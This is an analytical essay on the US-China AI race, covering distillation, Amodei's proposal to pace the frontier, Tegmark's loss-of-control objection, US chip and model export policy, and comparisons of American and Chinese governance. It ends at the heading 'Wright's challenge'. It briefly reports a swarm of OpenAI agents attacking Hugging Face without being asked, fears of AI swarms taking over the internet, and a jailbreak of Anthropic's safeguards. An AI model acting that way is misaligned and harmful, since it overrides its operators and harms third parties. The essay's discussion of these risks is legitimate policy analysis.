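The most disputed of these claims concerns distillation. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers on a huge scale. It calls this industrial espionage and says that this and access to restricted chips are the two workarounds that keep China close to the frontier.

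ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares several estimates of how much copying helps China. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. IFP thinks that China's shortage of compute should put it 13 months behind, and that distillation recovers about six and a half of those months. ChinaTalk suspects that the total benefit of following is somewhat larger, because a laboratory a few months behind can also buy older training data much more cheaply and use proven methods. It concludes that without these advantages China would be 13 or 14 months behind, which would put the American lead just inside Anthropic's range.

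IFP had little direct evidence and relied partly on experiments that DeepSeek published about its own models. The scale of the harvesting is easier to document. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese laboratories had conducted 16 million exchanges with its models, with MiniMax responsible for about 13 million of them. ChinaTalk cites an Alibaba campaign of 151 million exchanges in September. Many of these exchanges were about programming, one of the areas where Chinese models come closest to American ones.

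American laboratories may now be able to stop much of this. Anthropic hides its models' full reasoning from customers, and early evidence suggests that this measure and others have cut the amount of data harvested by 90 to 99 percent. The company expects attackers to find ways around these measures. Hiding the reasoning protects programming models less, because customers can still see the code and most of the steps a model takes to produce it.

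Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, objects to Anthropic's account in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter. He cites a warning by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that language as broad as Anthropic's could hurt American AI developers too. He also doubts that Anthropic is the right company to complain, since it paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations that it had pirated half a million books. The settlement has no bearing on how much Chinese laboratories copy, though it may make Anthropic a poor judge of other people's copying. Anthropic's request for a law clarifying that distillation attacks are illegal suggests that the present law is uncertain.

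### The lead as time to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

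Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so they could check what it was really doing. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, if they could verify that everyone was complying. In 2023, Amodei had seen little point in a pause, because researchers could learn little about controlling strong models from the weak ones available then. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

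China limits the second step. In a passage that Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows, because otherwise Chinese projects will pull ahead. He therefore wants the largest lead possible. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also asked Washington to refuse China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on the use of data centres abroad. In May Anthropic had valued the lead mainly because it would let democracies set the rules, but in September Amodei treated it as a limited time in which they could slow down.

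Suppose that an AI system's capability is the length of task it can complete, measured in the time a skilled person would need, and that this length doubles every four months. A 12-month lead is then three doublings, or a factor of 8, and a 24-month lead is six doublings, or a factor of 64. If the follower's best system can do one day's work, the leader's can do eight days' work with a 12-month lead and about three months' work with a 24-month lead.

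If the leader halves its pace and the follower carries on as before, the follower gains half a month every month and closes a 12-month gap in 24 months. In general, a leader that is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *p* of its old pace has *L*/(1 − *p*) months before the follower catches up.

| Lead at the start | Advantage in task length | Level after, if the leader halves its pace | Level after, if the leader stops |
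|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 times | 14 months | 7 months |
| 12 months | 8 times | 24 months | 12 months |
| 24 months | 64 times | 48 months | 24 months |

Whether the leader stops completely or only slows down, its rival catches up once the total delay equals the lead. Two years at half speed delay the leader by one year, the same as stopping for a year. The United States is now about seven months ahead, so it could not delay by the "year or two" that Amodei hopes for without falling behind China.

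### Would China slow down too?

The example assumes that the follower's pace does not depend on the leader's. If Chinese laboratories owe much of their progress to American ones, they would slow down too. If the leader halved its pace and the follower fell to three-quarters of its own, a 12-month lead would last 48 months instead of 24.

ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion without this arithmetic. It expects that limiting American laboratories' compute or research methods would erase a sizable part of the US lead, though probably not all of it. Holding finished models back for longer safety tests might not reduce the lead at all, because Chinese laboratories would have to wait just as long for something new to copy. The United States could then regulate its companies without waiting for an agreement with China.

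This help would fade as the gap closed, because the follower would have less left to copy. Anthropic's own policies would also weaken it. Blocking distillation would extend America's lead, but it would also make Chinese laboratories more independent, so they would slow less when American ones did. If American laboratories stopped AI systems from doing AI research and Chinese laboratories did not, the Chinese laboratories might even speed up, and could pass the American ones sooner than the table suggests.

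Zilan Qian of GovAI, a research institute, doubts that the US government would use a longer lead to slow down. People in Washington told Qian that America should get further ahead first, but nobody could say how far would be enough. Whenever Chinese models lag, someone points to another Chinese strength, such as electricity or talent. Qian thinks these worries are mostly mistaken. For instance, electricity cannot replace missing chips, and of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. If American leaders treat every Chinese strength as a reason to get further ahead, they will never feel ready to slow down. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

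The same difficulty applies to Anthropic. Amodei wants his company to lead "a race to the top", in which it builds AI carefully and competitors copy its safety practices. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race to build superintelligence makes others race too. He considers Anthropic's safety practices far from adequate, so he does not think spreading them makes up for the extra speed.

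### Tegmark's objection

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who heads the Future of Life Institute, called the plan the "entente delusion" within weeks of its first appearance. He argued that the world was closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If the democracies won the race before solving that problem, they would lose control of the winning system, and their values would make no difference to what it did. Tegmark called this a suicide race because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, both sides would lose if either built AGI before knowing how to control it.

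He proposed instead that each country adopt binding safety standards, like those for medicines and aircraft, and develop AI tools for particular purposes without building uncontrollable AGI. The United States and China would each hold back to avoid losing control of their own country, so neither would have to trust the other's good intentions. Both would then have a reason to stop anyone else from building AGI.

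In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei says that the risks of AI depend on how people build it and that the right choices can make those risks very small. He thinks a halt is neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts his confidence without arguing for it.

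With the September proposal, Amodei now accepts part of Tegmark's point, that AI could outrun people's ability to control it and that careful companies need more time than competition allows. He and Tegmark still disagree about how hard it is to control AI and what China would do if America held back. If an extra year or two is enough to solve the control problem, a lead of 12 to 24 months could be very valuable, but if the problem takes decades, no lead that Anthropic considers possible would be long enough. And if Chinese leaders are as afraid of losing control as Tegmark expects, the danger that Amodei wants the lead to prevent is smaller than he thinks.

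### Good countries and bad ones

Ding objects to the idea that the world must choose between an American lead and authoritarian rule. He shares the concern about AI surveillance but thinks much more would have to happen before China keeping pace led to repression around the world. Americans once expected the internet to spread democracy, but it did not free China, Russia or Iran. He thinks people who expect Chinese AI to spread dictatorship are making the same mistake in reverse. However, the comparison does not fully answer Anthropic's fear about automation, because automated repression could keep an existing dictatorship in power even if dictatorship spread to no other country.

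Ding also doubts that AI would change the military balance within weeks. In his research on earlier technologies, he found that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. China has also been slow to spread some new technologies, such as cloud computing, which its businesses adopt at half the American rate. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, a lead of 12 to 24 months matters much less, and the drawbacks of export controls matter more, because China would have time to build its own chip industry. Ding made this case in the spring, before the acceleration that Amodei described in September, but faster AI research would not by itself make armies adopt the results faster.

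Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks he asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Amodei does not explain how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, or why it should outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. If AI does become powerful enough to outweigh all of these, Bauschard asks why the United States should expect to remain in control of it. This leads back to Tegmark's objection, because assuming more powerful AI to explain the danger from China also makes it harder to be sure that any government could control it.

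Other critics don't trust the United States to hold the lead. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, accuses Amodei of describing terrible powers and then handing them to the American military. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has a contract with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million. Amodei answers that democracies must be able to outclass autocracies militarily, within the limits he set in January.

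Anthropic has tried to show that the Party's aims are unusually dangerous. Chhabra (2025), its head of national security policy, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Party seeks control of the most important technologies and has no interest in coexistence. He cited "dual circulation", which he described as a policy to free China from foreign suppliers while making other countries depend on China. This is evidence that Beijing wants economic leverage, but weak evidence of what the Party would do with superintelligence. Anthropic's third policy is also meant to make other countries rely on one side's technology.

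### Beijing's answer

Amodei published his September essay on a Saturday, and Beijing had responded by Monday. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global cooperation on AI, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. Chen Yixin, the head of state security, published his own essay that Sunday. He accused "certain nations", meaning the United States, of using their advantage in AI to hold back other countries, and warned that AI in hostile hands could threaten China's political system. Amodei and Chen each described the other side's lead as a danger, much as Jervis's security dilemma would predict.

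Trump also rejected Amodei's proposal, though for the opposite reason. He called attempts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, thinks Amodei has made his own third step harder. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to *The Straits Times*, he calls it unrealistic to label China a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. He would start from what both countries stand to lose, as the American and Soviet governments did in Cold War arms talks.

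Despite the hostile language, the two governments arranged a hotline for reporting AI incidents before the end of September, and Amodei welcomed it in November. But a hotline requires neither side to give up anything in the competition, whereas limits on the pace of AI development would. In 2024 Amodei wanted to offer countries like China a share of AI's benefits if they stopped competing. He now wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps its export controls in place.

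## The US government's pursuit of global AI dominance

Amodei can only advise the US government, which made AI dominance its official policy in January 2025, the week Donald Trump returned to office. It has since pursued that policy through executive orders, export deals and chip rules.

### What the government means by dominance

In *Executive Order 14179* (2025), Trump committed the United States to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order gives a legal definition of AI but does not define dominance or name a rival. Most of it is about removing the policies of his predecessor, Joe Biden. Trump had already revoked Biden's 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI, and he now told officials to review everything the government had done under it and to suspend or rescind whatever hindered dominance.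 He also gave them 180 days to write a plan.

Vice President JD Vance explained the policy to foreign governments at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. He said American AI would be the world's "gold standard" and the most powerful systems would be built in the United States with American chips. He also said authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, censorship and propaganda, and that buying their technology meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". Vance offered partnership, but said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke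 to Europe* (2025) describes a widening three-way rift over AI.

The Trump administration published its AI plan, "Winning the Race", in July 2025. In a summary of the plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House says that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance". In his foreword to the plan, quoted by Computer Weekly, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Taken literally, this means a unipolar world, at least in technology.

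The measures are much less dramatic. Asia Times counts more than 90, including faster building permits, a stronger electricity grid, chip factories and training for workers. The plan's introduction also gives a commercial reason for racing, which is that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and reap "broad economic and military benefits". This is closer to a competition for customers than to Aschenbrenner's race for a decisive weapon. Even if America won most of the world's customers, China's army could still use Chinese AI.

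Values matter less in these documents than in Aschenbrenner's or Amodei's essays. The full plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls for open-weight models "founded on American values" and for tests of whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. But much of its material on values concerns a dispute among Americans. It tells officials to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk, and tells federal agencies to buy only from developers whose models are free of "top-down ideological bias". The fear that AI could make a dictatorship permanent, which is a large part of the essays' case, hardly appears. Vance came closest to it in Paris, when he spoke about surveillance.

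Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* reports that, by November 2026, Trump had said in an interview that whoever wins the AI race wins, and that only America and China are in it.

### Selling the whole stack

On the day the plan came out, Trump also signed an order to sell American AI abroad, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025). The "stack" is everything a country needs to use AI, from chips to finished applications. Under the order, the Commerce Department invites groups of companies to propose packages that must include hardware and cloud services, data systems, AI models, security measures, and applications for a field such as medicine or farming. The companies name the countries they want to sell to, explain who would own and run the data centres, and list the federal help they want. The winners get priority access to government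 loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance.

Trump's two reasons in the order were to strengthen relationships with allies and to "secure our continued technological dominance". He also wanted other countries to depend less on AI from America's adversaries. They would presumably depend on American AI instead, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump announces AI Action Plan for the United States* describes this dependence as the policy's aim.

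In January 2025 the Biden administration proposed worldwide rules on who could have advanced chips. According to the think tank CNAS (2025), allies and partners objected strongly. Trump withdrew the rules before they could take full effect and announced large AI deals with Gulf states. Many governments must have preferred being offered American technology to having their access rationed.

The offer comes with conditions. Under the Action Plan, the US would provide the stack to countries "willing to join America's AI alliance" and expect them to copy American export controls. If an ally sells China what America withholds, the plan recommends using tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which lets Washington restrict goods made abroad with American technology. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) criticizes the plan for treating the rest of the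 world as a market that either America or China will supply, and for offering allies little beyond the chance to buy.

Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* supports promoting American technology, partly because Chinese AI products are subject to the Communist Party's "comprehensive leadership". But Brookings thinks the all-in-one packages may be harder to sell, because a government that wants to run its own models on American chips has little use for a bundle of American chips and models.

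### Two policies for Chinese customers

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, described the strategy as "promotion and protection", according to the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. America would promote its technology to friends and protect it from adversaries. This strategy doesn't settle what to do when an adversary is also a very large potential customer, and supporters of American dominance disagree about it.

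One group would deny China advanced chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces this policy to the controls Biden introduced in October 2022 and to the theory that compute is a "choke point", meaning something AI needs and a few countries control. The administration accepts this theory in the Action Plan. It wants chips that can report their location, closer monitoring of buyers in countries where smuggling is likely, and new controls on the parts of chipmaking machines, because existing controls mostly cover whole machines. Anthropic and some other AI companies also support denial.

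The other group, whose best-known members are Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and David Sacks, would sell chips to China. They argue that a ban gives Huawei a home market without serious competition and the revenue to design better chips. If Chinese programmers keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, they will find it hard to switch, Huawei will grow more slowly, and American technology will remain the standard. The same reasoning applies in the Gulf or South-East Asia, where a customer whom America turns away can go to Huawei.

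This dispute rests on a disagreement about what kind of contest AI is. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, distinguishes a race to a finish line from a "platform race", which is won by whoever gets the most people to build on their technology. Selling chips to China helps an opponent in the first kind of race but gains a customer in the second. Graylin, who worked in the Chinese technology industry for 35 years, thinks there is no finish line. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion thinks there is one, or something close to it, and will find Huang's argument reckless.

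Washington has tried both policies in quick succession. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, to stay within Biden's export limits. It is mainly useful for running finished models, which is also important for systems that reason at length before they answer. The Trump administration banned its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed the ban in July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales. In December Trump allowed sales of the much stronger H200 in return for 25 percent. The payments are hard to justify under either policy, because they don't reduce any security risk from the chips and they discourage sales that might serve American security.

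Beijing then declined to cooperate with H200 sales to China. Graylin writes that Chinese companies needed Beijing's permission to buy the chips, and that remarks by Lutnick suggested none had been sold by the spring of 2026.

Chinese companies could still rent remote access to restricted chips abroad, because export law covered only goods that cross a border. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the law to such rentals. November's licensing rule for large rentals also divides the two groups. It makes denying chips to China more effective, but data centres in places like Malaysia may lose some of the customers for whom they bought American hardware.

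| | If denial works | If selling works | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese chipmakers | They stay far behind | They lose customers to Nvidia and improve slowly | They still trail Nvidia, but Chinese laboratories have trained some models on their chips |
| Chinese AI models | They fall further behind as AI needs more compute | They stay close, but depend on American chips | They trail by months, partly thanks to rented and smuggled American chips |
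| Chinese government | It wants American chips and cannot get them | It lets companies buy them | It restricted legal purchases |

Graylin's main evidence against denial is that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three months while the controls were getting stricter. He gives no source for the present gap, which is well below Epoch AI's average of seven months. Even if his figures are right, Chinese laboratories might have caught up completely without the controls. Graylin concedes that the controls have hurt Chinese chipmakers in the short term and might buy time in a war. He also claims that the American plan does not mention China, although one of its headings is "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies".

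The harms of denial are easier to establish. The Cairo Review essay puts the damage to chip companies and their suppliers at hundreds of billions of dollars over time, and China has retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths and other minerals. The essay also warns that a belief in Beijing that American companies were close to AGI might prompt it to act against Taiwan, where the most advanced AI chips are made. Few supporters of denial discuss this danger. The essay also claimed in 2025 that China's leading AI companies have little or nothing to do with its armed forces, but this looks doubtful now that the USCC has found those forces seeking Nvidia's best processors.

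The argument for selling chips to China has the more basic problem, because it needs Beijing's consent. China's dependence on American chips is valuable to Washington only if Washington could one day cut off the supply, and Chinese leaders know this. They had watched the United States ban the H20 and then allow it again within three months, and had heard the commerce secretary compare the American product to a drug. Turning down the H200 was a sensible way for them to keep a market for Huawei. It also slowed China's own laboratories, so it had some of the effect that supporters of export controls in Washington wanted.

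### Foreigners lose access to Fable 5

In June 2026 the government applied export controls to AI models themselves. Anthropic had released two models on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards against misuse in areas such as hacking. Mythos 5 was the same model with some of those safeguards removed. NDTV Profit's *What Makes Fable 5, Mythos 5 Prized Assets Of United States* (2026) reports that Anthropic had so far limited access to its Mythos models to about 200 organisations, including the US government.

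On Friday the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone instead of sorting its customers by nationality. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. It warns that a company could break such an order unknowingly, for example if its internal software automatically sent a foreign employee's request to the model.

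*US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes how officials had reportedly found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a trick that gets a model to do what its safeguards forbid. It objected that this did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, but promised to comply and called the matter a misunderstanding. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, replied that some things matter more than "pre-IPO valuation", a reference to Anthropic's planned sale of shares, and ended with "America First. Always".

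The order may have had as much to do with Anthropic as with foreigners. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that the company had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had blacklisted it as a supplier. Officials also had a plausible security reason, since experts thought Mythos models could greatly speed up attacks on old computer systems, including those of banks. Whichever motive was stronger, a hospital in Denmark would have lost the model over a dispute in which neither it nor the Danish government had any say.

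### What dependence looks like to an ally

Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, reasonably calls the order a reversal. For a year the administration had urged other countries to build on the American AI stack. The order showed that it could remove the best part of that stack over a weekend without publishing its evidence, and it drew no distinction between Britain and China. Vance had warned in Paris about chaining a nation to an authoritarian master. Depending on a democracy is much better, but a country that has built on American AI still cannot easily switch.

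Allies had doubts about relying on Washington well before June, as their reaction to Biden's chip rules showed. In 2025 The Cairo Review also warned that AI development was becoming more secretive and that allied governments would find it harder to know how close the leaders were to AGI. What June 2026 added was a working example. A government that takes it seriously can do one of three things:

- Keep buying American and accept the risk, perhaps with a second supplier in reserve.
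- Pay for its own models and data centres, which people usually call "sovereign AI". Few countries can afford to do this at the frontier.
- Run an open-weight model on its own computers. Nobody can switch it off from abroad, and a small one will run on modest hardware.

The last option is the cheapest, and it is where China is strong. Graylin reports that Chinese open models have become the usual foundation for sovereign AI in the poorer countries of China's Belt and Road programme. The administration anticipated this problem and, in the Action Plan, encourages American companies to publish open-weight models, partly for their "geostrategic value". A good American open model would reassure allies and gain users because Washington could not take it back, but Washington would also give up control over those users and could not keep the model from China.

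Dominance that comes from dependence is partly self-defeating. Each time Washington uses its power to cut customers off, it gives them a reason to rely on America less, as Beijing concluded from the H20. Allies may still stay, because American models remain the best available and most users would lose less from a few weeks without Fable 5 than from permanently using a second-rate substitute. But an ally that stays for lack of an alternative will leave when it gets one, which makes it a weaker basis for a lasting coalition than Amodei's plan assumes.

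### Staying ahead as a reason not to regulate

The administration has openly used the race as an argument against domestic rules. The Action Plan argues that "to maintain global leadership in AI", private companies must be free of "bureaucratic red tape". It directed agencies to consider withholding AI funding from states with burdensome AI laws, and to review the Federal Trade Commission's investigations for anything that unduly burdened innovation. Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025) sums up the plan as permission for industry to move as fast as it wants in the name of global competition. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked Sacks to draft a single federal law to replace them. According to Lautier, the federal law was still unwritten almost a year later.

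When Amodei and others called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump telephoned Huang on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports. He called the idea that AI would take over the world "a hoax" and said people who attacked AI were playing into the hands of its opponents, possibly including China. Trump agreed to the incident hotline with Xi Jinping that month but was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

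Instead of legislation, Trump offered an agreement. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Outside auditors could still be useful if they are free to publish what they find. But a company that takes its promise seriously and delays a model loses customers to one that doesn't, and the accord has no penalty to offset that disadvantage. Two weeks earlier, Amodei had asked for more than the accord provides.

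The administration has a better reply to its critics than Trump's talk of hoaxes suggests. The Action Plan acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and proposes research on how to interpret and control them. It also calls for the government to test whether leading models can help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and for laboratories that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers who screen their customers. States may keep "prudent laws". Vance argued in Paris that the companies asking for safety rules are often the big ones, which can afford to comply when new competitors cannot. That is a fair warning about any rule a leading laboratory helps to write, but it doesn't address whether the danger is real.

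Trump softened his position in an interview with CBS on 8 November, after his party had lost the midterm elections. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he said "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not put America in "a deep second position" behind China. When the interviewer, Ross Douthat, mentioned industry leaders who see a 10 percent chance that AI destroys humanity, Trump answered that the Justice Department could manage the risk. He recalled telling the head of one large AI company to get ready for prison.

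Trump was wrong when he told CBS that China has no guardrails. Graylin calls China's AI industry one of the most heavily regulated in the world and notes that the government reviews models before their public release. Douthat made a similar point when he mentioned the guardrails of a totalitarian state. A defender of Trump could answer that rules meant to protect the Party from criticism do little to slow research on more powerful systems, which is probably true of many of those rules. But Beijing also kept its own companies from buying better chips, so it is willing to slow them down for an aim it cares about more.

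The argument also depends on how much a particular rule would reduce the American lead, and nobody in the administration has given a figure. An audit might shorten the lead by a few days, while a ban on using AI to build better AI might eliminate it. Without an estimate for each rule, an appeal to "second place" rules out both equally. If ChinaTalk is right that longer safety tests might not reduce the lead, at least some rules would have little effect on it.

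The government is not really opposed to controlling AI. The June order was more drastic than most of the safety laws that the industry has fought, and it took effect within hours. Two days earlier, Anthropic had asked for a federal power to block dangerous models. But officials made their decision without a published standard, so the company could not prepare for it or test its models against one. A law would at least have specified what the company had to prove.

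Congress may write one. Vesti.bg's *Тръмп е готов да работи с демократите по предпазни мерки* reports that the Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, which could bring stricter oversight, and that investors worry this would slow growth. The Nasdaq share index fell 5.5 percent on 5 November, its worst day since April 2025. Trump has said he would work with the Democrats on safeguards but not which ones he would sign.

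## Would American power be used better than Chinese power?

Trump, Amodei and Aschenbrenner want an American lead for different reasons, but all of them need it to be true that the United States would use its power better than China would. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. A country with a large enough lead in AI can impose some of its values on everyone else.
2. American values are better than those of the Chinese Communist Party.
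3. The United States would act on its values even if no other country could hold it to them.
4. It would still have those values decades after winning.

Public debate is mostly about whether American values are better than China's. Someone who is sure they are better can still doubt that the US government would live up to them without a rival, or that it would continue to over time.

The word "values" also changes meaning during the argument. It can mean what a population believes, how far laws and institutions constrain a government, or how a state treats foreigners. A country can do well on one and badly on another. Victorian Britain, for example, had a parliament, independent courts and a free press, but it ruled India without Indians' consent.

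| Meaning of "values" | Who needs it | What counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What the population believes | People who expect a freer culture to make better moral choices over centuries | Public opinion, and whether the government follows it |
| How far institutions constrain the government | Aschenbrenner and Anthropic, who fear a dictatorship that nobody can remove | Elections, court cases, democracy ratings |
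| How the state treats foreigners | Anyone who claims that the whole world would be better off | Wars, coercion, and what foreigners think |

America constrains its government better than China does. The most common mistake is to conclude from this that America would also treat the rest of the world better, when about 96 percent of the world's people are not American and cannot vote in American elections.

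### The case for the American side

American voters can remove their leaders, and in November 2026 they took control of both chambers of Congress away from the president's party. Courts can overturn a president's decisions, and newspapers can print what officials want to hide. These institutions make it easier to discover and stop mistakes, though they don't guarantee good policy. Chinese citizens have no comparable way to correct or remove their national leaders.

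Xinjiang is the clearest example of how a government without such constraints has used AI. Police there feed surveillance data into the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which picks out people for investigation. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the phone app that officers used with the system and found that it directed them to people whose behaviour was lawful, such as using too much electricity or leaving home by the back door. Some of the people it flagged were sent to detention camps. No Chinese court, newspaper or opposition party was free to challenge this.

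The United States has also collected data on its own people in bulk. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was gathering records of millions of Americans' phone calls. Newspapers published the story, a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the programme was unlawful, and Congress ended it the same year. The government did stop the programme, but only after it had run for more than a decade and been exposed by a leaker who had to flee the country. The reform protected Americans but let the agency keep intercepting foreigners' communications abroad without individual warrants.

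In online debates about whether Chinese AGI would be worse than American AGI, defenders of the American side also argue that the United States would be generous. They say an accountable government would have to consider public opinion when deciding how to use AGI. Once machines can build and run factories by themselves, they argue, the government could gain friends by making the rest of the world rich at very little cost. That is possible, but the present administration wants other countries to depend on American AI, and it cut foreigners off from Fable 5 over a weekend.

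They also argue that a society that tolerates disagreement is more likely to improve its morals, as Western countries did when they extended their concern to peasants, women, minorities and animals. This would matter enormously if the winner's ideas guided civilisation for centuries. Some reply that a Communist Party with unbeatable AI might become more tolerant, because it would no longer fear dissent. But firmly established dictatorships have rarely relaxed, and the freedom to dissent is worth little if dissent can never change anything.

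The argument about moral progress seems to depend on what American and Chinese people believe. Taiwan suggests that institutions matter more. It shares much of China's cultural heritage, yet *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) ranks it 29th of 179 countries for liberal democracy, one place above Britain. The Party's rule is a better explanation of China's behavior than Chinese culture is.

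A population's beliefs also have little effect unless its government follows them. dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI* reports a finding from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index that in all 50 American states, worry that AI rules will be too weak outweighs worry that they will be too strict. Trump nevertheless ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. So if "American values" means what Americans believe, those values tell us less than one might hope about how the US government would use AI.

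### Limits on each government

The ranking of Taiwan comes from V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg. V-Dem typically asks five or more experts to rate each aspect of a country's politics, such as censorship or the independence of judges, and combines their ratings into an index from 0 to 1. Its index of liberal democracy covers elections and the checks on a government between elections.

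China is in the bottom tenth of the ranking for 2025, along with North Korea, Russia and Saudi Arabia. The United States is 51st, down from 20th a year earlier.

| V-Dem score for the United States | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Electoral democracy | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Limits that Congress sets on the president | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Limits that courts set on the president | 0.90 | 0.84 |

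The fall in the liberal democracy score is by far the largest one-year fall for the United States in V-Dem's data, which begin in 1789. Only 36 of the more than 25,000 yearly scores for all countries followed a larger drop. According to Nord and colleagues, Viktor Orbán took over four years to weaken Hungarian democracy as much. They attribute the American fall mainly to a rapid concentration of power in the presidency, which Congress has largely stopped questioning. In 2025 Trump signed 225 executive orders, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor subjects.

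The courts have held up better, though Trump has found ways around them. When the Supreme Court limited his use of tariffs, he insulted the justices and imposed a new 10 percent tariff under a different law.

These scores are expert judgments, and a Trump supporter might suspect that they reflect political scientists' dislike of him. V-Dem gives a likely range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the 2025 score, and even the top of that range is well below its best estimate for 2024. Pew Research Center compared three ratings of American democracy and found that all had fallen over the past decade, with notable declines in 2025. V-Dem is probably right that American democracy has declined, though it may be wrong about how much.

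V-Dem may also have missed some good news. It reassesses elections only in election years, so its latest score reflects the 2024 vote. Nord and colleagues expected the 2026 midterms to be decisive, and the opposition won them. If the new Congress restrains the president, the score for congressional limits on the president, which fell the most, could recover quickly.

The American government is still far more constrained than the Chinese one, but the gap has narrowed since Aschenbrenner published his essay in 2024. The institution that has weakened most is Congress, which would have to write laws on the military use of AI.

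### Wright's challenge

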